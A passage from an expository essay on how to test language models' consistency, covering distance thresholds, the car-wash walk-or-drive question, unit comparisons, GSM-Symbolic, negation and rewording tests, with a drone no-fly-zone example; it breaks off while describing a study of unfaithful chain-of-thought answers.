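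Suppose a model calls every pair close at 0 km and none at 100 km, with the share falling linearly in between, so that its answers are evenly split at 50 km. If a tester samples distances evenly from 0 to 100 km, *G* is 50% and the curves cross at 50 km. If the tester samples only from 0 to 50 km, *G* is 75% and the curves cross at 25 km. The threshold halves even though the model would answer each question the same way. Fitting *D* avoids this problem because it estimates the distance at which the answers are evenly split.

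The choice of answer options is enough to explain the clustering in the UK multiple-choice results. For "Which ward is close to Y?", the team offered one ward within 47.76 km and two beyond it, and for "far" it offered one beyond and two within. A model that picks at random would therefore choose nearby wards for one third of its "close" answers and two thirds of its "far" answers. Its two curves would still cross around 47.76 km, where the nearby wards end and the distant ones begin, as would a perfect model's. The team rightly warns that these thresholds reflect the format and not better spatial understanding, but the thresholds could cluster this way even if the options did not influence the models at all.

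The models do not all cluster near the label, although the study's text says they do. Six of the eight UK thresholds are between 90% and 95% of it, but Mistral-7B v0.3 is at 59% and v0.2 at 118%. The study's table shows that models lose accuracy on multiple choice in only 3 of 16 cases when their own threshold replaces the label, whereas the text reports losses for nearly all models. The origin of the label is also unclear, because the study calls 47.76 km the mean distance in one place and the median in another, and these differ unless the distances are balanced around the middle. The individual figures are provisional until the team resolves these discrepancies.

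Thresholds were tens of kilometres in the UK and mostly more than 1,000 km in the US, but this difference doesn't establish that models adapt "close" to the setting, which would contradict O'Sullivan and his co-authors. The curves can only cross within the range of sampled distances, and no two places in England are 1,000 km apart, so the US thresholds would have been much larger even if the models had used the same idea of "close" in both countries. The two papers also used different tasks, as one supplied reference points and the other relied on what the models knew about named places. A model that doesn't know where two wards are can misjudge their closeness whatever it takes "close" to mean. Comparing places that are, say, 150 km apart in both countries, with the distance stated, would test directly whether the setting changes the answer.

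### Stating the distance and the threshold

Radouane and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the no-fly-zone test. They added the coordinates, distance and compass bearing to each question, together with the rule that places are close if the distance is no more than the threshold and far otherwise. To judge closeness, a model only had to compare two stated numbers, as it would compare a drone's distance with the zone's radius.

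This helped surprisingly little, and accuracy on the yes-or-no questions mostly stayed around 50%. No model improved by more than 1.93 percentage points on average across questions about distance, direction and boundaries. Some models did better on the multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-8B did best, answering 66.7% of those about distance correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The team concludes that the models don't reliably connect words such as "close" with the corresponding numbers.

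If larger models behaved in the same way, their revealed thresholds in the no-fly-zone test would be far from 1.0, or their curves would be nearly flat. There is reason to doubt that they would, because the prompts contained coordinates and bearings irrelevant to closeness, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The team dropped reasoning because it found it largely ineffective. But in its preliminary tests, which supplied no measurements, reasoning raised accuracy on the yes-or-no questions for seven of the eight models, by 3 to 14 percentage points. On multiple choice, it lowered accuracy for seven of the eight. A fairer test of whether these models can apply a stated threshold would give only the distance and the rule, and would include a version with reasoning.

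### When distance should not matter

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away in order to wash a car. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, report that all four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, whether the distance is 50 m or 50 km, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question has no correct threshold, so if a model's answers switch from "walk" to "drive" at some distance, every answer below that distance is wrong.

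The question spread quickly. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put it to 53 models on behalf of Opper, a company that sells access to such models. In a single run, 11 chose "drive". When he repeated the question ten times, five models answered correctly every time, 15 did so between one and eight times, and 33 never did. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" in the single run, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution, but it was wrong in all ten repeats.

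Wunderlich also had a survey company put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% correctly chose "drive". GPT-5 did about as well, with seven correct answers out of ten. The survey participants had only two buttons and no further context, so some may have answered without much thought. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people always get easy questions like this right.

Most of the wrong answers mentioned that 50 metres is a short distance, but a test at one distance can't show that the distance caused the error. Li and colleagues tested seven open models at 14 distances from 10 m to 100 km. They compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near, and with two other errands that require the car, buying petrol and replacing a flat tyre. They calculated the probability of "walk" and "drive" as the model's immediate answer, rather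 than collecting answers. The table shows the shortest distance tested at which "drive" was more probable than "walk".

| Model | Car wash | Petrol station | Tyre shop | Coffee shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 3 km | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 50 m | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 500 m | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 3 km | 3 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 500 m | 3 km | 3 km |
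| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | 3 km | 10 km | not within 100 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 10 m | 100 m | 500 m |

Six of the seven models changed their answer to the car-wash question at a threshold between 100 m and 3 km, although distance should not affect the answer. The models also differed greatly on the coffee-shop question, for which GPT-OSS-20B still favoured walking at 100 km. Results for the petrol station and the tyre shop were broadly similar to those for the car wash, so the problem is not limited to car washes.

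Li and colleagues then compared the curves, measuring the preference for walking as log P(walk) − log P(drive), so that a value of 2 means "walk" is about seven times as probable as "drive". When the car had to come along, the preference still fell with distance in much the same way as for the coffee shop. The whole curve was lower by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model, but at short distances that was usually not enough to outweigh the preference for walking. If the models' answers had reflected the need for the car, the value would have been negative at every distance, and the curve could have been flat.

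GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash right at every distance, but its curve had the same shape. It only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 m away, so a small reduction in that preference was enough to make "drive" the more probable answer. In Wunderlich's test, which asked for an explanation along with the choice, the same model answered correctly only once in ten runs. A revealed threshold therefore depends on the question's format as well as the model, so testers should keep the format constant when comparing scales.

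The same kind of error could occur in the no-fly-zone test. If a model combined the stated radius with a general association between long distances and "outside", the radius would shift its answers without fully determining them, and the fitted ratio would fall as the zone grew. The car-wash results make this a reasonable hypothesis but don't confirm it, because Li and colleagues tested unstated requirements, whereas the no-fly-zone question states the radius.

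### Numbers, prompts and newer models

Other work supports the idea that numbers in a question can distract models from what matters. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added irrelevant figures to each. The more figures a task contained, the less often the models pointed out that it was impossible and declined to carry it out. The best model did so in 54.8% of cases. The team had selected tasks that made a model fail, so these rates don't show how common such errors are in everyday use. A tester could similarly add the drone's speed and battery level to some of the no-fly-zone questions, since neither affects whether the drone is inside the zone.

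The surrounding prompt also affects the answer. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 m away, 20 times under each of six conditions. With no other instructions, the model never recommended driving. When told to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it recommended driving in 85% of runs. In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same instructions alone produced 100 correct answers out of 100. Inside two longer prompts of the kind commercial products use, they produced 0 and 6 correct answers out of 20. Anyone who fits a threshold with a bare test prompt should therefore repeat the test inside the product people will use.

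Newer models can also answer the car-wash question correctly for the wrong reason. A model that recommends driving may have taken into account that the car must be there, or it may tend to recommend driving regardless. The question may also have been in the training data, since it was widely shared. To separate these possibilities, Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the sensible choice, such as replacing a couch that someone has to move with a lamp. Human raters checked every pair, and the team tested ten models on them, using the versions of the commercial models available in July 2026.

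Claude Opus 4.6 chose the more cautious option in essentially every run when it was necessary, but also in 18% of runs when it was not. The human raters made the same mistake in about 10% of cases. All ten models made this mistake more often than they overlooked a real requirement, so a test with only questions like the car wash would overstate how well they understood the situation.

Errands that require bringing the object along remained the hardest. GPT-5.4 answered these questions correctly in 47% of runs. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the ten models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

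## Testing changes of numbers and units

The car-wash results show that a stated distance can affect a model's answer when it should not. A model can also understand a situation correctly but make mistakes with the numbers. A tester can check for this by writing the drone's distance differently, which should not change the answer, or by moving the drone and asking for the same calculation with new values, which may change it.

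The base question in the table is about a drone 4 km from the centre of a zone with a radius of 5 km. The last column assumes that the model answered this question correctly.

| Change | New lengths | Correct answer | What an error points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert both lengths | 4,000 m and 5,000 m | Same | Trouble with the unit or with longer numbers |
| Convert one length | 4,000 m and 5 km | Same | Comparing without a proper conversion |
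| Change the notation | 4000 m, "four thousand metres" or 4e3 m, and likewise for 5,000 m | Same | Misreading a way of writing numbers |
| Multiply by 100 | 400 km and 500 km | Same | An effect of magnitude |
| Multiply by 137 | 548 km and 685 km | Same | An effect of magnitude or of less familiar digits |
| Put new values in | 6 km and 5 km | Depends on the values | A slip in the method or the arithmetic |

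Some of these changes alter two things at once. Converting 5 km to 5,000 m changes the unit and adds three digits. If the model fails after the conversion, the tester can ask about 4,000 km and 5,000 km. A correct answer suggests the long numbers are not the problem.

Notation can also change a question's meaning. "5.000 km" means five kilometres to an American reader and five thousand to a German one, so a tester should avoid it. The shorthand 5e3, which programmers use for 5 × 10³, is unambiguous but rare in ordinary questions. Replacing a drone's height above the ground with its height above sea level changes the quantity, not just the unit, because the two heights are measured from different points.

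### Templates and harder arithmetic

To produce many questions with new values, testers write a template, a question with variables in place of numbers. For example:

> A circular no-fly zone has a radius of *R* metres. A drone *D* metres from the centre flies straight outwards at *V* metres per second. How many seconds does it take to reach the boundary?

The answer is always (*R* − *D*)/*V*. In the template, *D* must be smaller than *R*, and *V* should divide *R* − *D* exactly if the tester wants a whole-number answer. A computer can then fill in the values and calculate each answer.

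With *R* = 50, *D* = 20 and *V* = 10, the answer is 3 seconds. With *R* = 51,833, *D* = 20,417 and *V* = 28, it is 1,122 seconds. The method is the same, but the second division is much harder to do without a calculator. A model that gets only the first one right has failed to carry out the method with larger numbers, but it has not contradicted itself, because the answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other. The inside-or-outside question does not get harder in this way, because deciding whether 400 is less than 500 takes no more arithmetic than deciding whether 4 is less than 5.

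To find out whether arithmetic caused the error, the tester can also ask for (51,833 − 20,417) ÷ 28 as a separate question. If the model gets that wrong too, its error on the drone question is weak evidence about its reasoning. The tester can also have the model write a short program and let a computer do the calculation.

Small errors also accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without an error only about 61% of the time. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this with tasks that can be made more tedious without requiring any new idea. One task was to count how often certain words occur in a paragraph. In the longer paragraphs, GPT-4o scored 100% when counting one word and 30% when counting six. OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons before answering, still scored 95% with six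 words, but fell below 40% on much longer paragraphs, even with only three words.

### How splitting numbers into tokens can affect comparison

Later models still differ in whether they receive digits in groups or one at a time. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) shows that GPT-4o receives the digits of "922,436.38" as the tokens "922", "436" and "38", while Gemini 2.5 Pro receives every digit separately.

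A model can't reliably compare two numbers by their first tokens alone. If digits are grouped in threes from the left, "1000" becomes "100" and "0", while "999" stays whole, so the smaller number has the larger first token. The same happens if every digit is a separate token, because 999 starts with 9 and 1000 starts with 1. In both cases, the model has to take the length of each number into account.

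A decimal with more digits can be smaller than one with fewer, which isn't true of positive whole numbers. Malek and colleagues mention 9.11 and 9.9 as a pair that confused earlier models. A model that treats the digits after the point as whole numbers would choose 9.11 as the larger number, because 11 is larger than 9. This plausibly explains the error, but the wrong answer alone can't confirm it.

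Mixing notations causes errors even when each number is easy to read. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found that GPT-4.1 could work out 5.7 × 10² and could tell whether 570 or 580 is larger, but made many mistakes on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Smaller models were right on only 50–70% of such comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers could still read each number's approximate size, and which number was larger, from the models' internal activity, so the models often failed to use information they had.

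### Comparing lengths in different units

Comparing quantities with different units takes another step, because a model has to combine each number with its unit. In the question "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?", the larger number belongs to the shorter length. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied how models answer such questions. They asked about lengths and weights in metric and imperial units, using numbers from 0.001 to just under 10,000. They tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without a chain of thought.

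The team measured how close each comparison was with a margin,

*M* = (log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the numbers, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the sizes of their units, and the logarithms are to base 10. The first bracket is the number gap and the second is the unit gap. If *M* is positive, the first quantity is larger. If it is negative, the second is. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number gap is about 1.96 and the unit gap is −2, which gives a margin of −0.04.

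All seven models did well when the margin was far from zero and worse as it approached zero. Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be harder than comparisons within one system. Writing "centimeter" instead of "cm" tended to help, as did putting the quantities after the question "Which is larger?" instead of before it, but neither change removed the drop near equality. Token splitting does not seem to be the main cause, because Qwen3 mostly receives numbers as single digits and Olmo 3 mostly receives them as groups of three digits, but both families showed the same pattern.

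Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one quantity to the other, using simple formulas that each drew on different information. The table shows how much of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences each formula explained for metric lengths. "Nearly equal" means a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, so the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Nearly equal lengths |
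|---|---|---|
| The correct margin | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| The sizes of the number gap and unit gap | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

The crudest information predicted the models' preferences best, especially when the lengths were nearly equal. The team concludes that the models' behaviour looks more like a combination of rough heuristics, such as "this number is larger" and "that unit is larger", than like exact conversion.

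The 2.2% is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. The team fitted a straight line to comparisons of all sizes, and that line is almost flat near zero, so even a model that always chose correctly would get a low figure there. The evidence that the models relied on rough cues comes from their errors near equality and from how well the two cues predicted their preferences.

The team also located parts of the models' internal activity that corresponded to the number gap and the unit gap, replaced them with the same parts from other questions, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. With Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths, the answer matched the prediction in roughly 88% to 96% of cases in the middle layers, compared with 50% by chance. Replacing the activity that corresponded to the two lengths on a common scale worked less well.

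This shows that the gaps influence the answer, but not that the model uses them crudely. The number gap and the unit gap add up to the correct margin, so a model could compare numbers with numbers and units with units and still be right every time. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't identify a unique mechanism.

### An example with 900 m and 1 km

A tester can write this comparison in four ways, all with the same margin:

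| Comparison | Number gap | Unit gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 m and 1 km | 2.954 | −3 | −0.046 |
| 0.9 km and 1,000 m | −3.046 | 3 | −0.046 |
| 900 m and 1,000 m | −0.046 | 0 | −0.046 |
| 0.9 km and 1 km | −0.046 | 0 | −0.046 |

In the last two rows, the units match and the larger number is the right answer. In the first two, one length has the larger number and the other has the larger unit, and these differences almost cancel out. A model that relies on rough cues could be inconsistent within one question family, answering pairs with matching units correctly and pairs with mixed units incorrectly.

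A correct answer on one mixed pair, in which the larger number has the smaller unit, does not show that a model can convert units. A model that always picks the larger unit in such pairs will correctly rank 1 km as longer than 900 m, but it will also rank 1 km as longer than 1,100 m. The tester should therefore ask about both 900 m and 1,100 m. In the drone version, where the zone has a radius of 1 km, such a model would place both drones inside the zone.

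The earlier no-fly-zone test used the same unit for the distance and the radius. Giving the radius in kilometres and the distance in metres would make it a test of unit comparison. All eight of its ratios except 0.5 fall within the range where Sasaki and colleagues found the models least accurate. A shift in the revealed threshold would then need checking, since the mixed units could have caused it.

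A chain of thought may well prevent these errors. In one example, a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B converted 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm before correctly choosing 46.431 mm. When the lengths were very different, it sometimes just wrote that one was tiny. The team published sample answers but no accuracy figures for this model, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

### GSM-Symbolic and the effect of new values

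The best-known test with new values is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). The researchers turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates in which the names and numbers could be changed. They generated 50 versions of each template, making 50 test sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models on them. They also reviewed ten samples from every template by hand and checked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

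Scores on the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names. Most models also did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to an average of 79.1%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had been in the training data, and that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

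Gemma 2 9B's scores varied between sets with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, less than the 4.1 points or so expected if the model had an independent 79.1% chance of answering each problem correctly. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that chance is the wrong comparison, because anyone who understands a problem should solve every version of it. That is a fair standard for consistency, but applying it requires checking each template separately. The team did so for versions with new names but the original numbers, which rules out harder arithmetic as an explanation for any failures. Gemma 2 9B still failed some versions of problems it had solved in their original form.

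Larger numbers may explain some of the changes in performance. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new versions of the problems contained larger numbers than the originals. They retested 20 of the open models, taking into account that versions of the same problem are related, and only eight showed a statistically significant change. For four of them, the change was no longer significant after they controlled for the size of the numbers. When the eight models wrote programs instead of doing the arithmetic themselves, larger numbers no longer predicted errors.

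Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation. They checked the calculations that Gemma 2 9B wrote out and found that 98.9% were correct on the original problems and 98.3% on the new versions. But if a problem takes four calculations, the model would get all four right 95.7% of the time on the original problems and 93.4% on the new versions. Arithmetic errors would then account for about 2 of the 8 points by which its score fell, leaving most of the drop unexplained.

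The re-evaluation doesn't prove that the other 12 models were unaffected, because a test with only 100 original problems can easily miss a real drop of a few points. All 20 models were also small and are now old. But the result does undermine the claim that new numbers expose a lack of reasoning in language models generally, particularly as GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the original problems and 94.9% on the new versions.

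### Adding an irrelevant clause

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

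Adding such clauses lowered accuracy far more than changing the numbers did. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4% and Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause did not generally restore their scores.

A forum post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), argues that many of the supposedly irrelevant clauses could reasonably affect the answer. Apple had not released the questions, so to repeat the test, the writer had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 1,000 problems. Of these, 945 were usable, and GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. The writer then tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

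With all the clauses, accuracy fell almost as much as in the original study. With only the 117 approved clauses, it fell by 0 to 2 points, a drop not distinguishable from zero. The result was similar when Claude Opus judged the clauses, although it approved about three times as many.

The data don't support the post's conclusion that the findings from 2024 no longer describe the best models. GPT-4o is one of the 2024 models, and its drop also disappeared after the filtering. If the filter is sound, the original test exaggerated the problem from the start, and the re-test is not evidence that models have since improved.

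The filter used a language model to decide which clauses were irrelevant, so it may have kept the ones that language models easily ignore. Its decisions also seem inconsistent, since it approved a clause about unpaid leave in an earlier month but rejected one about a lower price "last month". The writer suggests that a mention of unusually small fruit is a reasonable cue to leave them out, but few people would do so if asked for the number of kiwis. Having people solve the problems with and without the clauses would show which ones are ambiguous. Until someone does that, the re-test shows that models can ignore clearly irrelevant clauses, but not how much of the original drop came from ambiguity.

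### When one number changes the problem

Changing a number can also change the reasoning a problem requires, and a model may miss this. In a well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? The answer is no, and proving it takes some mathematics. When Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, the answer became obviously yes, because the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon.

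The team simplified 97 familiar puzzles in this way, and every model did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%, o3 from 87.6% to 74.2% and GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%. Many answers repeated steps from the original puzzle's solution. On the chameleon question, o1 correctly answered yes, but it adapted the argument for the original puzzle and never mentioned the simple pairing.

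To check whether the models were relying on memory, the team gave 64 of the easy versions a new setting, with football fans in place of chameleons. All nine models tested did better on these than on the easy versions whose wording resembled a famous problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 55% to 66%, and o3 from 75% to 80%.

Putting new numbers into a published puzzle can lead to two kinds of error. The model may get the new calculation wrong, or it may repeat the answer to the original puzzle. Using an unfamiliar setting as well helps to distinguish these errors. No-fly zones are useful for this because they are not the subject of famous puzzles.

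### Which old failures have gone

Language models were once notoriously bad at counting the letters in a word such as "strawberry". Malek and colleagues tested a harder version, counting one letter in a whole paragraph. GPT-4o scored 15% and o1 scored 100%. Two other reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored no more than 15%, so o1's success did not extend to reasoning models in general. Changing only the numbers in a problem no longer lowered the scores of some of the best models of 2024, as GPT-4o's results on GSM-Symbolic show.

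Recent commercial models also seem to handle units well when they reason in steps. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested models on worked solutions whose steps contained disruptive unit conversions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each lost 3 percentage points of accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2, leaving all three at 95% or higher. The conversions were in the solution, not the question, so this is only indirect evidence about how the models would handle a question that gives a drone's distance in metres and a radius in kilometres.

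*GSM-SEM* (2026) made larger changes to school problems, altering the people, objects and relationships while keeping the calculation and the answer the same. Accuracy fell for 14 leading models, and fell further when the problems came from sets that already had altered numbers or wording, such as GSM-Symbolic. In the strictest setting, the average drop was about 28%. Because the facts changed along with the numbers, the drop can't be attributed to the numbers alone.

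The known failures in direct comparisons across units or notations are in models that answer without reasoning first. Sasaki and colleagues tested only small open models, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so these findings may not apply to the newest models. A tester can easily check this by asking a new model, with no room to reason, whether 900 m and 1,100 m are each longer than 1 km.

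## Testing changes of wording and logical form

A tester can also keep the numbers fixed and change the sentences around them. To try several kinds of change on one question, it helps to start with a question that contains a rule:

> If a drone is less than 5 km from the centre of the zone, the radar tracks it. Drone A is 4 km from the centre. Does the radar track drone A?

The correct answer is yes. Each row of the table rewrites one of the three sentences and leaves the other two as they are.

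| Change | New sentence | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The radar tracks any drone that is under 5 km from the centre. | Yes |
| Passive voice | Is drone A tracked by the radar? | Yes |
| Negation | Is it false that the radar tracks drone A? | No (reversed) |
| Double negation | Is it false that the radar does not track drone A? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the radar does not track a drone, the drone is at least 5 km from the centre. | Yes |
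| Reversed comparison | If 5 km is more than a drone's distance from the centre, the radar tracks it. | Yes |

Only the negation reverses the answer, and a second negation restores it. The tester should write down the expected answer to each variant before running the test, because a program that checks only for identical answers would mark a correct model as inconsistent.

### Mistakes to avoid when rewriting

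To form the contrapositive of a rule, the tester swaps its two halves and negates both. Swapping without negating gives "If the radar tracks a drone, the drone is less than 5 km from the centre". This doesn't establish whether the radar tracks drone A, so the correct answer changes from yes to "cannot be determined". Negating both halves without swapping them has the same effect. The negation of "less than 5 km" is "at least 5 km", not "more than 5 km", though the two differ only for a drone at exactly 5 km.

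A correct contrapositive is also harder to apply than a paraphrase. The model has to work out that if the radar did not track drone A, the drone would be at least 5 km away, but the drone is closer than that. A model may fail because of this extra step and not because of the wording.

A tester can reword a comparison by swapping the two things compared, replacing the comparing word with its opposite, or doing both. Suppose drone B is 6 km from the centre and drone A is closer. "Is drone A closer to the centre than drone B?" and "Is drone B farther from the centre than drone A?" mean the same because both the order and the word have changed. "Is drone B closer to the centre than drone A?" changes only the order, so the answer is no. If the drones were equally far away, the answer to all three questions would be no, so the tester should choose unequal distances.

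The answer to a negated question can be ambiguous. Someone who replies "no" to "Does the radar not track drone A?" may mean either that the radar tracks the drone or that it does not. Asking "Is it false that...?" avoids this, as does having the model answer in a full sentence. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* includes questions beginning "Is it not correct that...?" and others that use "incorrect", so it can be used to check whether the word "not" causes errors when the meaning stays the same.

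### Results on 350 question families

Gu and Chen applied most of these rewrites in CRTBench, their set of 1,750 questions in 350 families. Every family has a negation and a double negation, 300 have a passive version, and 290 have a contrapositive. The remaining rewrites involve either words such as "all" and "some" or a rule about "and" and "or". Gu and Chen tested five models in April 2026, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

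| Model | Base questions correct | All five correct | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
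| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

The "all five correct" column, which Gu and Chen call family consistency, accounts for reversed answers. Each question has its own label, so a model that answers yes to the base question must answer no to the negation to pass. But the score measures correctness as well as consistency, since a model whose five answers are logically compatible but all wrong fails.

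The columns for single rewrites are harder to interpret. Gu and Chen describe them as the share of families in which the model got both the base question and the rewrite right. By that definition, a figure covering all 350 families could not exceed the model's accuracy on the base questions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash has 98.6% for negation and 96.9% for the base questions. The figures probably show how often the two answers are consistent with each other, whether or not they are correct. The two measures would barely differ for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, which got only four base questions wrong.

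That model failed 139 families. It had trouble with about 80 contrapositives and 54 double negations, compared with 19 negations and 4 passives. Gu and Chen conclude that logical changes, not surface changes, cause the inconsistency, but the other models fit this pattern less well. Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well on contrapositives as on passives, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on contrapositives.

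The models also handled some logical rewrites well. "The drone is not in zone 1 or zone 2" means the same as "The drone is not in zone 1 and not in zone 2", an equivalence called De Morgan's law. Every model scored 100% on rewrites of this kind except Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 96%.

Gu and Chen also apply their labels loosely. They count "Is the ground made wet?" as the passive of "Is the ground wet?". One of their contrapositives asks whether a claim that cats are not mammals would be incorrect, which is a double negation. So a column doesn't isolate a single logical operation, and GPT-5.4-mini's large drop on contrapositives may reflect several difficulties.

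### The mixed effect of more reasoning

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's share of fully correct families from 60.3% to 85.4%. GPT-5.4 failed 47 families without reasoning and 47 with high effort, but they were mostly different families. Without reasoning, 25 of the 47 consisted of questions that stack several negations around a plain statement such as "cats are mammals". With high effort, only 3 were of this kind, but 40 consisted of questions about "all" and "some", to which the model kept answering "Cannot be determined". When questions about "all" and "some" are excluded, high effort raised GPT-5.4's score from 85.7% to 97.7%.

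Gu and Chen attribute the failures on "all" and "some" to excessive caution, but some of them may have another cause. In everyday speech, "The radar tracks all drones in the zone" suggests that there is at least one drone there. In modern formal logic, the sentence is true even if there are none, so it doesn't imply that the radar tracks some drone in the zone. A model that reasons for longer could be applying the formal convention. Anyone writing such questions should state that the group is not empty.

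Telling the models to think step by step raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by only 1.4 percentage points and left GPT-5.4's unchanged, so the effort setting, where a model has one, is a better way to test whether reasoning helps. o4-mini, an older OpenAI model built to reason before it answers, scored highest.

### Negation when the answer is not yes or no

Models handled simple negation well in CRTBench, but they only had to choose among three answers. Yoon, Lim and colleagues reported much worse results on open questions in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026). They asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?". Any city except Madrid would correctly answer the second question, but answering "Madrid" to both would be a contradiction.

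The team built about 105,000 examples from six existing question sets by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For each model, they then looked only at questions it had answered correctly before negation. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer after negation in 52.0% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. Both models are newer than any in CRTBench, and their rates were within the 37% to 71% range of the six open models.

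The more confident the open models were in the original answer, the more often they repeated it when the question was negated. They also tended to give particular answers to negated questions. For example, a model that tends to name Paris when asked what is not a country's capital will do well on Spain and badly on France. The team examined the internal activity of four open models and found that negation weakened the original answer and strengthened a common alternative of the same kind, but the models still gave the original answer if it was strong enough.

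The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't show that newer models have become worse at negation. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, and a reader could take the "not" for a mistake. The team screened the questions for grammar and ambiguity, but asking people the same questions would show how much of the failure comes from the odd wording. A tester can avoid this problem by using a natural question with only one correct answer, such as "Which of drones A, B and C is not inside the zone?" when exactly one of them is outside.

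### Reversed comparisons and the reasoning behind them

Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its explanation was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it wrongly answered no again, this time with the explanation that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

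The example comes from Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They tested 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions about subjects such as places, people, books and films. The questions in each pair differ only in the order of the things compared, so the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. They chose fairly obscure subjects to make the questions hard, had each model reason step by step, and collected ten answers to each question.

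The team counted a pair of contradictory answers only if it met three conditions. The share of correct answers had to differ between the two questions by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no on that type of question in general, and do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning. The table shows the share of pairs that met all three conditions.

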